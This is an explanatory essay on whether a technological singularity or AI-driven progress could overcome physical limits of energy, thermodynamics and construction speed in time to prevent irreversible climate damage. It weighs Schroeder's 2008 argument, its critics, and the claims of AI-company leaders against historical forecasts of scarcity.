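# Whether a technological singularity could outrun the limits of energy, thermodynamics and climate change

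## What kinds of physical limit could hold technology back?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology improves too fast for people to predict, usually because minds smarter than human ones have taken over improving it. Some people expect such an event, or a milder burst of AI-driven invention, to end energy scarcity and stop climate change. Critics reply that physics limits what any technology can do, that power plants and factories take time to build, and that new technology may arrive after the damage has become permanent. These are separate claims that each need their own evidence, though critics often present them as one argument.

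### The singularity and the intelligence explosion

Mathematicians call a point a singularity when a quantity grows without bound near it, as 1/x does when x shrinks toward zero. John von Neumann, a founder of computing, applied the word to the accelerating pace of technology in a 1950s conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam later paraphrased. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary human progress in mind. The argument about smarter machines came from the statistician I. J. Good.

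In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means rapid growth in AI ability because AI systems improve AI systems. His machine is close to what people now call a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build his machine before the twentieth century ended. No one did, but AI companies now discuss AI systems improving AI systems as a near-term matter. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The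 Adolescence of Technology* that one generation of AI might be building the next on its own within one or two years.

Good's argument leaves open how large each improvement is and how long each round takes. If every generation gained half as much as the one before, ability would approach a fixed limit, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never passes 2. The argument is also about design, and a better design for a reactor or a solar cell still has to be manufactured.

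Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030 (*The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993). He saw four routes to it. Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, along with their users, could wake up as a single superhuman entity. Links between people and computers could grow so close that the users themselves count as superhuman. Or biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge said that every route except the biological one depends heavily on better computer hardware, so a physical limit on hardware would slow the other three and leave the biological route open.

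The best-known version of the idea comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil claims that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. The question-and-answer page for his book *The Singularity Is Near* gives 2045 as the date. In his account, growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large", a point his critics sometimes miss. The change looks like a break in history only to people who cannot keep up.

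Anders Sandberg's essay *Energy requirements of the singularity* lists nine meanings of "singularity", including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and infinite progress. Only infinite progress directly contradicts known physics. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which exponential growth would eventually outpace. Sandberg finds the energy needs of an intelligence explosion unclear. They could be modest if the missing step is an insight, but very large if it is a huge computational search.

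### Energy, power and the two laws of thermodynamics

Energy is the capacity to move or heat things. Its unit is the joule, roughly the energy needed to lift a small apple one metre. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A two-kilowatt kettle uses 2,000 joules every second.

The world uses about 633 exajoules of energy a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Spread over the 31.6 million seconds in a year, that is an average of 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Each person's share is about 2.4 kilowatts, a little more than an electric kettle draws.

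Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, take 633 exajoules as their baseline for annual world energy use. This matches the International Energy Agency's (IEA, 2025) figure for coal, oil, gas, nuclear power and modern renewables in 2024. Adding traditional biomass, mostly wood and dung burned by households, brings the agency's total for that year to 654 exajoules. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives 655 exajoules for 2025, while the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives a little over 600. Averaged over a year, all of these figures lie between 19 and 21 terawatts, which is close enough for any argument about physical limits.

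Two laws govern what people can do with this energy. The first law of thermodynamics is that energy never appears from nothing or vanishes. It only changes form, as when a car turns the chemical energy of petrol into motion. The second law is that energy spreads out. Heat flows by itself only from hot things to cold ones, and no machine can turn heat entirely into motion or electricity without causing some other change elsewhere.

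The second law of thermodynamics limits how much heat an engine can turn into work. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases the rest at a lower temperature T₂ can convert at most the fraction 1 − T₂/T₁, with both temperatures in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). For steam at 550 °C (823 K) and a river at 20 °C (293 K), the maximum is 64%. Better materials can raise T₁, and better engineering can bring a real turbine closer to the limit, but no technology can exceed it. Real plants fall well short. The IEA assumes that nuclear plants convert 33% of their heat into electricity, so it counts 31 exajoules of nuclear energy for reactors that delivered only about 10 exajoules of electricity in 2024.

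Together the laws explain why used energy ends up as heat. A car's motion turns into heat in its brakes, its tyres and the air it pushes aside. Walls and furniture absorb a lamp's light and warm very slightly. A computer turns practically all its electricity into heat within a fraction of a second. The first law means that all the energy still exists, but the second means that nobody can gather it up again without using more energy. Small exceptions include light that escapes through a window into space and energy that stays stored in a plastic bottle until someone burns it.

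This final heat includes more than the heat that engines waste. The energy think tank Ember, writing in the Energy Institute's review, estimates that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted. Much of that waste is avoidable. Ember notes that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a comparable petrol car. But the useful third of the energy supply also becomes heat after it is used. Efficiency lets people make the same journey with less energy, and so less heat, but all the energy they do use still becomes heat.

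### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. If it starts at D₀ and grows at rate r, after time t it reaches D₀ × e^(rt), where e is about 2.718. Its doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by r.

Kurzweil illustrates the effect with a lake where lily pads double in number every few days. When they cover less than 1% of the water, the owner sees no danger and goes on holiday. By the time he returns a few weeks later, seven doublings have increased the pads 128-fold, covering the lake and killing the fish.

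Energy use has followed a slower curve of the same shape. Nachtrieb and Smith give an average growth rate of 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024, which doubles energy use about every 32 years. According to the IEA, growth in 2025 was 1.3%, a rate at which doubling takes 53 years.

### Ceilings, speed limits and irreversible losses

From here on, "ceiling" means a physical maximum or minimum that no technology can pass. Heating a litre of water from 20 °C to the boil takes about 335 kilojoules of heat, and no invention will lower that number. An invention can, however, change where the heat comes from. A heat pump collects part of it from the surrounding air and so uses less electricity. The ceiling applies to the heat the water takes up. Treating it as a limit on electricity use is a mistake, and mistakes of this kind are common in arguments about what physics forbids.

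Carbon dioxide removal, which means taking the gas out of the air and storing it long term, has a physical limit too. Carbon dioxide makes up about 427 parts per million of the atmosphere, or one molecule in roughly 2,300. It mixes into the air spontaneously, so by the second law of thermodynamics, separating it again takes work. The minimum amount of work depends on the temperature and the concentration of the gas, so even a superintelligence could not lower it by inventing a better method.

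A speed limit is a bound on how fast people or machines can build or change something. Technology may relax it but cannot remove it. Builders usually wait about 28 days for concrete to reach its design strength. Warmth and additives shorten the wait, and prefabricated slabs can cure in a factory instead of on site, but the chemistry still takes time. The grid is often the slow part of the energy system. Solar output rose by around 30% in 2025, yet the consultancy Kearney, in the Energy Institute's review, reports that grids and storage are not growing as fast as generation, which limits what the new panels can do. The years needed to build a power line depend on permits, copper, transformers and trained crews rather than on a law of physics, and better technology would ease some of these constraints sooner than others.

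Kurzweil leaves this kind of limit out of his more dramatic figures. He calculates that scientists who think a million times faster than today's would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so his arithmetic is right for thinking. But concrete would not set any faster, and a ten-year experiment on battery ageing would still take ten years unless someone had found a trustworthy way to simulate it.

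An irreversible loss is damage that nobody can undo on any timescale that matters to the people deciding. If a farmer fells a 500-year-old oak, a new acorn needs 500 years to replace it. Similarly, Greenland's ice sheet could melt away over centuries to millennia, and snowfall would need many thousands of years to rebuild it. Whether a loss is irreversible is partly a judgement about whose timescale matters, since a geologist may call the ice sheet renewable but a coastal city cannot plan around its regrowth.

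Evidence that one of these limits is far away does not show that the others are. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, Earth intercepts about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight a year, some 8,600 times the energy the world now uses. This is a good answer to the claim that clean energy must run out soon, but it has no bearing on how many solar panels factories can make by 2035, or on whether an ice sheet survives until they have made them. Conversely, proof that growth must someday reach a limit does not show that it will do so this century.

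A technology that relaxes the speed limits on building would also bring the ceilings closer. At 2.14% growth a year, energy demand would need a little over 13 doublings, or about 420 years, to equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith suggest that AI could push the growth of electricity demand to 15% a year. If all energy use grew that fast, it would double in under five years and equal that sunlight in about 60. It is doubtful that anyone could sustain such growth, which would itself depend on the speed limits.

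People also disagree about which kind of limit a given problem falls under. An optimist may say that a lost ice sheet or an extinct species only looks irreversible because today's tools are poor. That argument is fair and will sometimes be right, but it turns the loss into a repair job, so the optimist must also estimate the minimum energy and construction time the repair would need.

What it means to "outrun" a limit therefore depends on the kind of limit. Technology can't exceed a ceiling, but engineers can stay below it, switch to a process with a different ceiling, or move the activity off the planet. For example, the Landauer limit is the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release at a given temperature, and a computer that avoids erasing bits avoids most of that heat. Speed limits involve a race between how fast people build clean energy and how fast emissions warm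 the planet, and a shorter doubling time for clean energy can win it. To prevent an irreversible loss, technology has to arrive before the loss happens. Robot factories that started up in 2060 would come too late for a coral species that died out in 2050, even if they doubled their output every year. One way to estimate how much room is left before such a date is a remaining carbon budget, which is the carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a stated chance of keeping warming below a stated level.

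## Why might a singularity come too late for the climate?

In *No time for the singularity* (2008), the Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder advised his fellow science-fiction writers to forget the singularity, because people would win or lose the fight over the climate before one could happen. His short essay, which first appeared on Worldchanging, a website about environmental solutions, is a blunt statement of the view that superintelligence would arrive after the damage had become permanent.

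### Schroeder's argument

The essay's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. In about 25 years computers will exceed human intelligence and rapidly make themselves godlike.
2. People have to deal with climate change within about ten years.
3. No intelligence, however great, can recover what the world has lost by then.
4. So the singularity is irrelevant to the outcome, even if it is real.

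Schroeder accepts the AI date only for the sake of argument, and calls the singularity a mythology. He supports the ten-year deadline with signs that scientists had underestimated the speed of climate change. Arctic changes were happening twenty years earlier than they had expected. Spring in North America was arriving two weeks early, which disrupted the breeding of migratory birds. He also worries about methane escaping from clathrates, icy deposits under the sea that trap the gas. This evidence is a reason to act quickly, but it would fit a deadline of five or thirty years as well as one of ten.

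He appeals to physics to argue that nobody can recover the losses: "Thermodynamics is thermodynamics, and no amount of godlike thinking can reverse the irreversible." This is the weakest step in his argument. The second law of thermodynamics allows a freezer to turn melted water back into ice, because the freezer draws electricity and releases heat into the kitchen. Earth gets energy from the Sun, so the law doesn't forbid removing carbon dioxide from the air either. Some losses are permanent, but usually for other reasons. If a frog species dies out and nobody has kept its DNA, the information needed to recreate it is gone. A melted ice sheet regrows too slowly to help the cities it flooded.

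Even if all three premises were true, Schroeder's conclusion would not follow without the further assumption that everything worth saving is either safe or lost by the deadline. Climate damage mostly builds up gradually, so a technology that missed the deadline could still prevent some of it. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, an essay that compares AI forecasts with climate dates, quotes projections for coral reefs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Reefs are projected to decline by a further 70–90% if warming reaches 1.5 °C, and by more than 99% at 2 °C. A technology that held warming to 1.5 °C would come too late for most reefs, but it could still save most of the remaining 10–30%.

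The Worldchanging version of the essay made another argument, which is missing from the text on Schroeder's own site. Fernhout (2009) quotes it in a mailing-list post also titled *No Time for the Singularity*. Schroeder argued that dealing with climate change takes social stability, resources and technology. He thought the world already had all three and lacked only the will to use them, but that in 25 years it would probably be short of at least two. He doesn't say which two, but a godlike AI would presumably supply the technology, leaving stability and resources as the likely shortages.

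This argument is better than the one from thermodynamics because it holds even if no loss is permanent. An AI might design an excellent reactor in 2033, but a country in a civil war would not build it. How widely the argument applies depends on how bad conditions get. Eclipse Phase's *End of the Week, End of the World*, a post on the website of a science-fiction role-playing game, quotes Schroeder and then pictures a lonely AI becoming superconscious in what may be the last research laboratory. In the game's own story, climate change has damaged Earth by the time the singularity comes, but has not come close to destroying it. Schroeder's choice between winning and losing leaves out this middle case, in which a late AI would still have plenty of people and factories to work with.

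### Help from intelligence short of a singularity

In June 2008, the futurist Jamais Cascio replied that Schroeder had considered only one kind of singularity, and that growing intelligence would help before any singularity arrived. He drew on Vinge's 1993 essay, which described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Only some of them involve a machine that improves itself to godlike status, and the ones that make people more intelligent could help gradually.

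Cascio's reply undermines the comparison of dates. Software that improves a battery is useful in the year someone writes it, whether or not a superintelligence follows in 2033. If help arrives gradually, some of it will come before Schroeder's deadline. But the reply doesn't show that this early help would be large enough, or that people would use their extra intelligence on the climate rather than on advertising or weapons.

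Cascio has since become more pessimistic about the early help. In *The current form of AI can actively weaken every characteristic of human resilience* (2026), he argues that generative AI erodes critical thinking and the ability to recognise and act on danger. He predicts that the industry will present each new system as the one that solves everything, and adds with obvious irony: "Undoubtedly, the Singularity will be a nifty sustainability strategy." He still expects advanced machine minds to leave the world better off in the second half of the century, but not within the next couple of decades. That timetable looks slow compared with Amodei's, but faster progress would not remove Cascio's worry about resilience, since people may rely even more on a system that is usually right.

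In the comments under the 2008 reply, the technology blogger Brian Wang disagreed with Schroeder, claiming that a godlike AI would make geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, easy. If Schroeder grants that the AI is godlike, he needs a specific reason why it could not cool the planet, and "thermodynamics" is not specific enough. But Wang's claim depends entirely on the assumption that the AI is godlike. A real superintelligence would have to build and run equipment, and cooling the planet would not bring back extinct species.

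Participants in the discussion also argued that the known solutions needed organisation and will rather than new inventions. Schroeder himself conceded that his essay was partly a straw man, meant to shake people out of complacency. The essay doesn't prove that AI can't help, but the complacency it warns about is a real danger. People may cut emissions less now because they expect a technical remedy later, which climate researchers now call mitigation deterrence.

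### Could environmental damage prevent a singularity?

Schroeder assumes that AI will arrive on schedule whatever happens to the climate. Kent Peacock, a philosopher at the University of Lethbridge in Canada, challenges that assumption in *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity* (2017). He argues that technological development depends on a healthy biosphere, and that Ray Kurzweil and other singularity theorists greatly underestimate this dependence, along with the risks from carbon emissions and species loss. If Peacock is right, a badly damaged planet might never produce a superintelligence.

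Peacock objects to relying on hypothetical advances in AI to get humanity through its ecological "bottleneck", though he does not want to halt work on information technology. He would rather foster human ingenuity, which he says is the one factor with a record of producing the innovations that saved people in earlier crises. The two approaches overlap, however, since people are using that same ingenuity to build AI.

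The dependence he describes is real. Chip factories need clean water and steady power, and a government coping with failed harvests has less to spend on research. Whether a singularity would come too late depends on how much climate damage it would take to stop AI development, and how soon that much damage could come. AI has improved very quickly since 2017 while the planet has kept warming, so the damage so far has not noticeably slowed it.

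*Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* describes one way that worse climate damage might disrupt AI development. An Atlantic current carries tropical heat to Europe, and meltwater from Greenland could shut it down. If early effects were severe and AI progress slow, crops or insurance markets could fail just as countries were racing to build the best AI. The essay presents the breakdown of international cooperation as a greater concern than a halt to the research, and it predicts that the cooling would take place over decades. Peacock's argument is therefore weak if superintelligence arrives in 2030, but considerably stronger if it arrives in 2080.

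Katzenstein (2025), in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, also accuses Kurzweil of neglecting present problems, and stresses that the most important events may be ones nobody can imagine beforehand. That is a reason to distrust any exact date for the singularity or exact deadline for the climate.

### Is the shortage one of knowledge or of will?

In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, Friedman (2026) returns to the idea that people already know what to do. Alex Friedman is a former chief financial officer of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and now co-heads Novata, a company that sells sustainability data. He wrote the commentary in January 2026 for Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion articles to newspapers. He accepts, for the sake of argument, the optimists' view that superintelligence can be built. He supposes that people finish building one in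 2035, after spending $15 trillion, and imagines their first conversation with it.

The people ask for a plan that will give humanity longer and more prosperous lives. The machine answers that they must first decarbonise the world economy, and at once. Warming is on course to reach 3 °C or more. The West Antarctic ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest have passed irreversible tipping points, beyond which their decline will continue on its own. The melting ice sheet will raise sea level by about ten feet (three metres), and the Amazon, one of the world's great absorbers of carbon, will start to release it. By the end of the century, heat and air pollution may kill as many as 30 million people a year.

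When the people ask how to decarbonise, the machine gives them a plan from their own research that they have had since the early 2020s. It costs more than $6 trillion a year in climate investment. The machine adds that starting is now harder, because they expanded fossil-fuel production to power the AI's data centres and financed this with hidden debts, which left them less money for anything else. Having waited until 2035, they must also manage a permanently altered planet while the financial system begins to fail under property losses that nobody will insure any longer.

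Friedman argues that climate change is a problem of willpower, which technology companies mistake for a problem of information. The $15 trillion for AI would last two and a half years at $6 trillion a year, and he doesn't claim that it alone would have fixed the problem. He wants the United States to adopt a broad carbon tax, as Singapore has done, and to modernise its electrical grid. His best evidence comes from countries that aren't waiting for a breakthrough. Uruguay runs its grid almost entirely on renewable power, and China is building twice as much solar and wind capacity as all other countries combined.

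Friedman wrote both parts of the conversation, so it is not evidence. He supposes a mind that seems able to solve any problem, then has it recite old reports. Optimists expect a superintelligence to invent things, such as a way to make steel without coal for less than it costs with coal. Such inventions would reduce the willpower needed to cut emissions. For example, a family that refuses to pay extra for a heat pump may buy one once it is cheaper than a gas boiler.

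Even with lower prices, someone still has to decide to close a coal plant that its owners have only just paid for, or to run a power line through a valley whose residents object. Vinge saw a similar problem in a future without superhuman minds, where he thought people would get a glut of technical riches and never properly absorb them.

Like Schroeder, Friedman appeals to thermodynamics. Once the world passes certain tipping points, he writes, even a superintelligence with nuclear fusion could not stop runaway climate change. Yet in 2035, after some tipping points have passed, his imagined machine still urges people to decarbonise, which makes sense only if much can still be saved. For instance, some of the 30 million yearly deaths would come from air pollution, and most of the soot from a power station clears within weeks after it stops burning coal.

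### Schroeder's dates in December 2026

Schroeder's 25 years end in 2033, a date he assumed only for argument's sake but which has held up well. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* used a forecast from the site Metaculus whose median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI roughly as capable as a person in all areas, was also 2033. The forecast put a quarter of the probability before 2028 and a quarter after 2045. It concerns a machine that can pass for human in a two-hour interrogation and assemble a model car, which is far less than a godlike AI could do. But in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that superintelligence itself is only a few years away.

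The ten-year deadline passed in 2018, and people still have not dealt with climate change. If 2018 had been the last chance, Schroeder's own remedies would now be too late, as would the AI's. The Worldchanging text recommends wind power, a global moratorium on coal, and agrichar, which is charcoal that farmers dig into soil to store carbon. Nobody in this debate thinks such measures became pointless in 2018, and Friedman was still calling for action eight years later. At most, some particular losses had become unavoidable by the deadline.

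The claim that losses cannot be reversed is also too broad, since it holds for an extinct species but not for carbon dioxide in the air. So there is no single deadline for a superintelligence, which may arrive too late to save one reef but in time to save another.

The conclusion that the singularity is irrelevant to the climate holds only if there is a single deadline for action, and there isn't one. In 2008, Schroeder dated the arrival of the AI fifteen years after the last moment when action could be useful. As of December 2026, his date for the AI is about seven years away, and plenty of avoidable damage would still come after it.

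He wrote that, until someone proves otherwise, people have to assume they will be using existing systems such as wind power. That advice still holds whether or not 2018 or 2033 is right. On the Metaculus figures, anyone who stopped cutting emissions in 2026 to wait for AGI would have a one-in-four chance of waiting at least 19 years, and any species that died out in the meantime would stay extinct. If a superintelligence arrived in 2028 instead, the cuts would have been less valuable but would still have prevented some damage.

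The argument about social stability also holds, because even a very clever AI needs working institutions to carry out its plans. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper about the problems that very fast AI progress could bring, argues that a superintelligence with good aims could solve some of them but not all. It also warns that events would move faster than human institutions can handle. A government already struggling with floods and failed harvests would find it hard to keep up.

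An early singularity might even make some climate losses more likely. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* notes that explosive economic growth could raise emissions even if data centres ran on clean power, since richer people fly more, eat more meat and buy more goods. If that growth pushed an ice sheet past its tipping point before cleaner technology caught up, the ice would be lost even though the AI had arrived before the tipping point.

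## Why do others expect advanced AI to solve the problem in time?

Several current and former heads of AI companies expect AI to help the climate far more than its electricity use harms it. They argue that AI could speed up the discovery of better batteries, solar cells and fusion reactors, and that robots could make labour, and therefore construction, very cheap. They also argue that past forecasts of scarcity mostly failed because people found ways round the shortage.

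### The promises

In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", OpenAI head Sam Altman listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he said would eventually become commonplace. Futurism quotes his estimate that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Three thousand days from September 2024 would end in December 2032, close to Schroeder's 2033. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman expects both intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s.

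In November 2026 Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that he hoped AI would bring "a net gain for energy availability in the world", according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). Al Bayan's *سام ألتمان من أبوظبي* reports that he spoke of raising production through new materials and better turbines. OpenAI had just agreed to work with Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, and some of the extra energy could be oil and gas, so a net gain in energy would not necessarily help the climate.

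Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, said in 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI and still have the problem (ITPro). He also said that conservation would not be enough, according to Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals*.

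Even if the world misses 1.5 °C, emissions from data centres affect whether warming stops at 1.8 °C or continues to 3 °C. Holding AI back could therefore still limit warming, rather than give up AI's benefits for nothing. Elsayed-Ali (2025) discusses Schmidt's bet alongside the emissions of Google and Microsoft, which rose 48% and 29% in a few years. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. That doesn't make him wrong, but nearly everyone who makes this case has a similar stake.

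Schmidt has since talked more about where the power will come from. Notes on the podcast *Moonshots EP 183* (July 2025) record him saying that electricity, not chips, is AI's natural limit, and that the United States needs another 92 gigawatts for it, the output of about 92 large nuclear plants. In March 2026 he urged technology companies to supply their own power (Schmidt, 2026, in *Eric Schmidt: big tech should power its own AI ambitions*).

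Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, makes a more modest claim in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduces. He says he is sure AI will help with climate and energy, and that he would worry much more about both if nothing like AI were coming.

### Faster discovery

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis also explains that the problems suited to today's AI have a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding had all three. An average protein could fold into roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, too many to try one by one. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures and then predicted the shapes of all 200 million proteins known to science.

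In a project announced in 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI to narrow 32 million candidate battery materials to 18 in about 80 hours. Chemists then made one and built a working battery that needed less lithium. The making and testing took months, so an AI search a thousand times faster would hardly have changed the finishing date.

Fusion power would be a larger gain. A fusion reactor joins light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does, and one common design holds the hot gas in place with magnets. In 2022 DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory trained an AI controller in a simulator, and it then shaped the gas in a real experimental reactor. A power station also needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, and there is much less data on that.

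Fusion forecasts have a poor record, including Altman's. He said in January 2025 that "fusion's gonna work" within a few years, thanks to Helion, a company he then chaired and had invested in heavily. Fortune (2025) notes that similar predictions he made earlier had not come true. Hassabis, who allows more time, told Fortune (2026) that he expects a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, with fusion or solar breakthroughs that solve the energy crisis. After a fusion breakthrough, people would still have to build the reactors.

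Amodei makes the best argument for a large speed-up in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what AI could do if all goes well. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half the progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years after they became possible. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that many more talented researchers, human or artificial, could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold.

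Energy research has similar cases. Chemists described lead-halide perovskites in the 1890s, but nobody reported a solar cell made from one until 2009. A tireless reader of old chemistry papers might have suggested making one much earlier. But perovskite cells still tend to decay in heat and damp, and the surest way to learn whether a panel lasts 25 years is to test it outdoors for a long time.

### Cheap labour

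The second argument comes from Altman's June 2025 essay. In his scenario, people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. If those robots can then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories, they can build more robots, which can build chip plants and data centres. This would be an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves. The same machines could also build solar farms and power lines.

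Labour is a bigger part of the cost of clean energy than many people think. An Australian household pays roughly a third as much for rooftop solar as an American one, though the panels are much the same. Most of the gap comes from installation, sales and permits. Robots could reduce the installation cost, but they could not shorten a town council's permit process or increase the amount of copper in low-grade ore.

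The robots would also need power before they could build power stations. Altman conceded in Abu Dhabi that although costs could fall in almost every other way, "atoms are still atoms", and when The National's editor asked what challenge he faced, he answered "Energy." In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, he called energy the binding constraint on building chips. He expected natural gas to supply much of it in the short term, and fusion and solar in the long term. An industrial explosion could therefore raise emissions at first, even if it later cut them.

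Efficiency has not solved the problem so far. Each query now takes a small fraction of the electricity it took a few years ago, but total use keeps rising because people want much more of whatever becomes efficient, as Altman admits in ABC Color's *Altman confía en que IA aporte "ganancia neta" de energía* (2026). Six years ago, OpenAI's heaviest user consumed about 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) a month. That is now about the average for everyone on Earth, and the heaviest user consumes 500 billion.

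### Why past forecasts of scarcity failed

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* had predicted mass famine, that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. World population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

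Simon argued that scarcity raises prices, and high prices make people look for new deposits, use less or find a substitute. Telephone companies, for example, replaced copper wire with glass fibre. He called human ingenuity the ultimate resource. If he was right, AI companies are learning to manufacture that resource, which is perhaps the optimists' strongest short argument.

Simon had the better theory of how markets respond to shortage, but the bet is weak evidence because he was also lucky with the dates. The price of tin fell partly because a producers' cartel collapsed in 1985. The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not.

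*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues, started a longer dispute. They built a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In its standard run, growth continued until resources became too costly to extract, and then industry and population collapsed before 2100. The book also included a table in which known oil reserves lasted 20 years if consumption kept growing, or 50 years if reserves were five times as large. Critics often say that the book predicted the end of oil by 1992, but it presented neither number as a forecast.

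A group at the University of Sussex made a better criticism when they reran the model in 1973. When they let technology improve resource supply and pollution control by a small percentage every year, the collapse came much later or disappeared. The result depended on how fast technology improved, which the model couldn't predict. Gaya Herrington (2021) compared later data with the model's runs and found that two matched closely. One ends in collapse and the other, which assumes rapid technical progress, in a much milder decline. The two runs had not yet diverged enough to tell which was right.

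One model run in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) matters more for the climate than the standard run. With resources doubled, industry grew larger, and pollution caused the collapse instead of resource depletion. The extra resources solved the shortage but created a problem with sinks, the places where waste goes, such as the atmosphere.

Simon's mechanism works well for sources such as copper, because their owners charge more as they get scarce. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so unless a government makes them pay, power stations face no extra charge as carbon dioxide builds up, and inventors have no rising price to spur them. Ingenuity can even make matters worse, since better drilling finds more oil to burn. Between 1980 and 1990, while the five metals were getting cheaper, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose from about 339 to 354 parts per million.

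In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that included carbon dioxide and global temperature. Simon refused. He said that what mattered was how well people lived, and that the bet was like betting on the state of the running track rather than on the athletes' times. He would have lost on carbon dioxide and temperature, though he was right that life expectancy would continue to rise.

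People have used innovation to protect sinks too, but usually after a government acted. Once the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, companies quickly brought substitutes to market. This history gives good reason to expect inventions that help the climate, but much less so without a carbon price or regulation.

### Kurzweil's solar forecast

In a February 2011 interview, Ray Kurzweil said that solar energy had been doubling every two years for 20 years and was "eight doublings" from meeting all the world's energy needs. At that rate, it would meet them in 2027.

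They will not happen by then. Solar panels generated about 65 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2011 and about 2,800 in 2025. That is 5.4 doublings in 14 years, or one about every two and a half years. The 2025 output was nearly 9% of the world's electricity, but only 10 of the 655 exajoules of energy that the world used, or 1.5%. This comparison slightly understates solar's contribution because much of the energy in fossil fuels is wasted. Counting the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity raises the share to about 4%.

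Kurzweil's starting point was also wrong. Eight doublings is a factor of 256, which implies that solar already supplied 0.4% of the world's energy in 2011, but it supplied about 0.1% at most. From 1.5%, solar needs six more doublings to match today's energy use, which would take until about 2041 at the recent pace.

He was still closer to the truth than many energy analysts, who spent those years predicting that solar growth would level off. His mistake was to assume that the past growth rate had to continue. In a 2024 article for *The Economist*, he wrote that solar did not yet dominate because the materials were still too expensive and inefficient and storage cost too much. He now expects AI to find better chemistries for both, whereas in 2011 he expected the growth trend alone to be enough.

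### What AI had achieved by late 2026

In July 2025, Schmidt described a "San Francisco consensus" that AI would produce world-class mathematicians and programmers within one or two years. On this view, physics, chemistry and materials science would then speed up, because other sciences depend on mathematics and code. The National reports that Altman said in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, with 10,000 AI agents that worked for about four days without any hierarchy.

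A computer can check a formal proof or test a program quickly and cheaply, so an AI can try a million times and keep the attempt that works. Steelmaking and cement production lack this advantage because new materials need physical tests. To test a new cement, for example, someone has to pour it, load it and wait.

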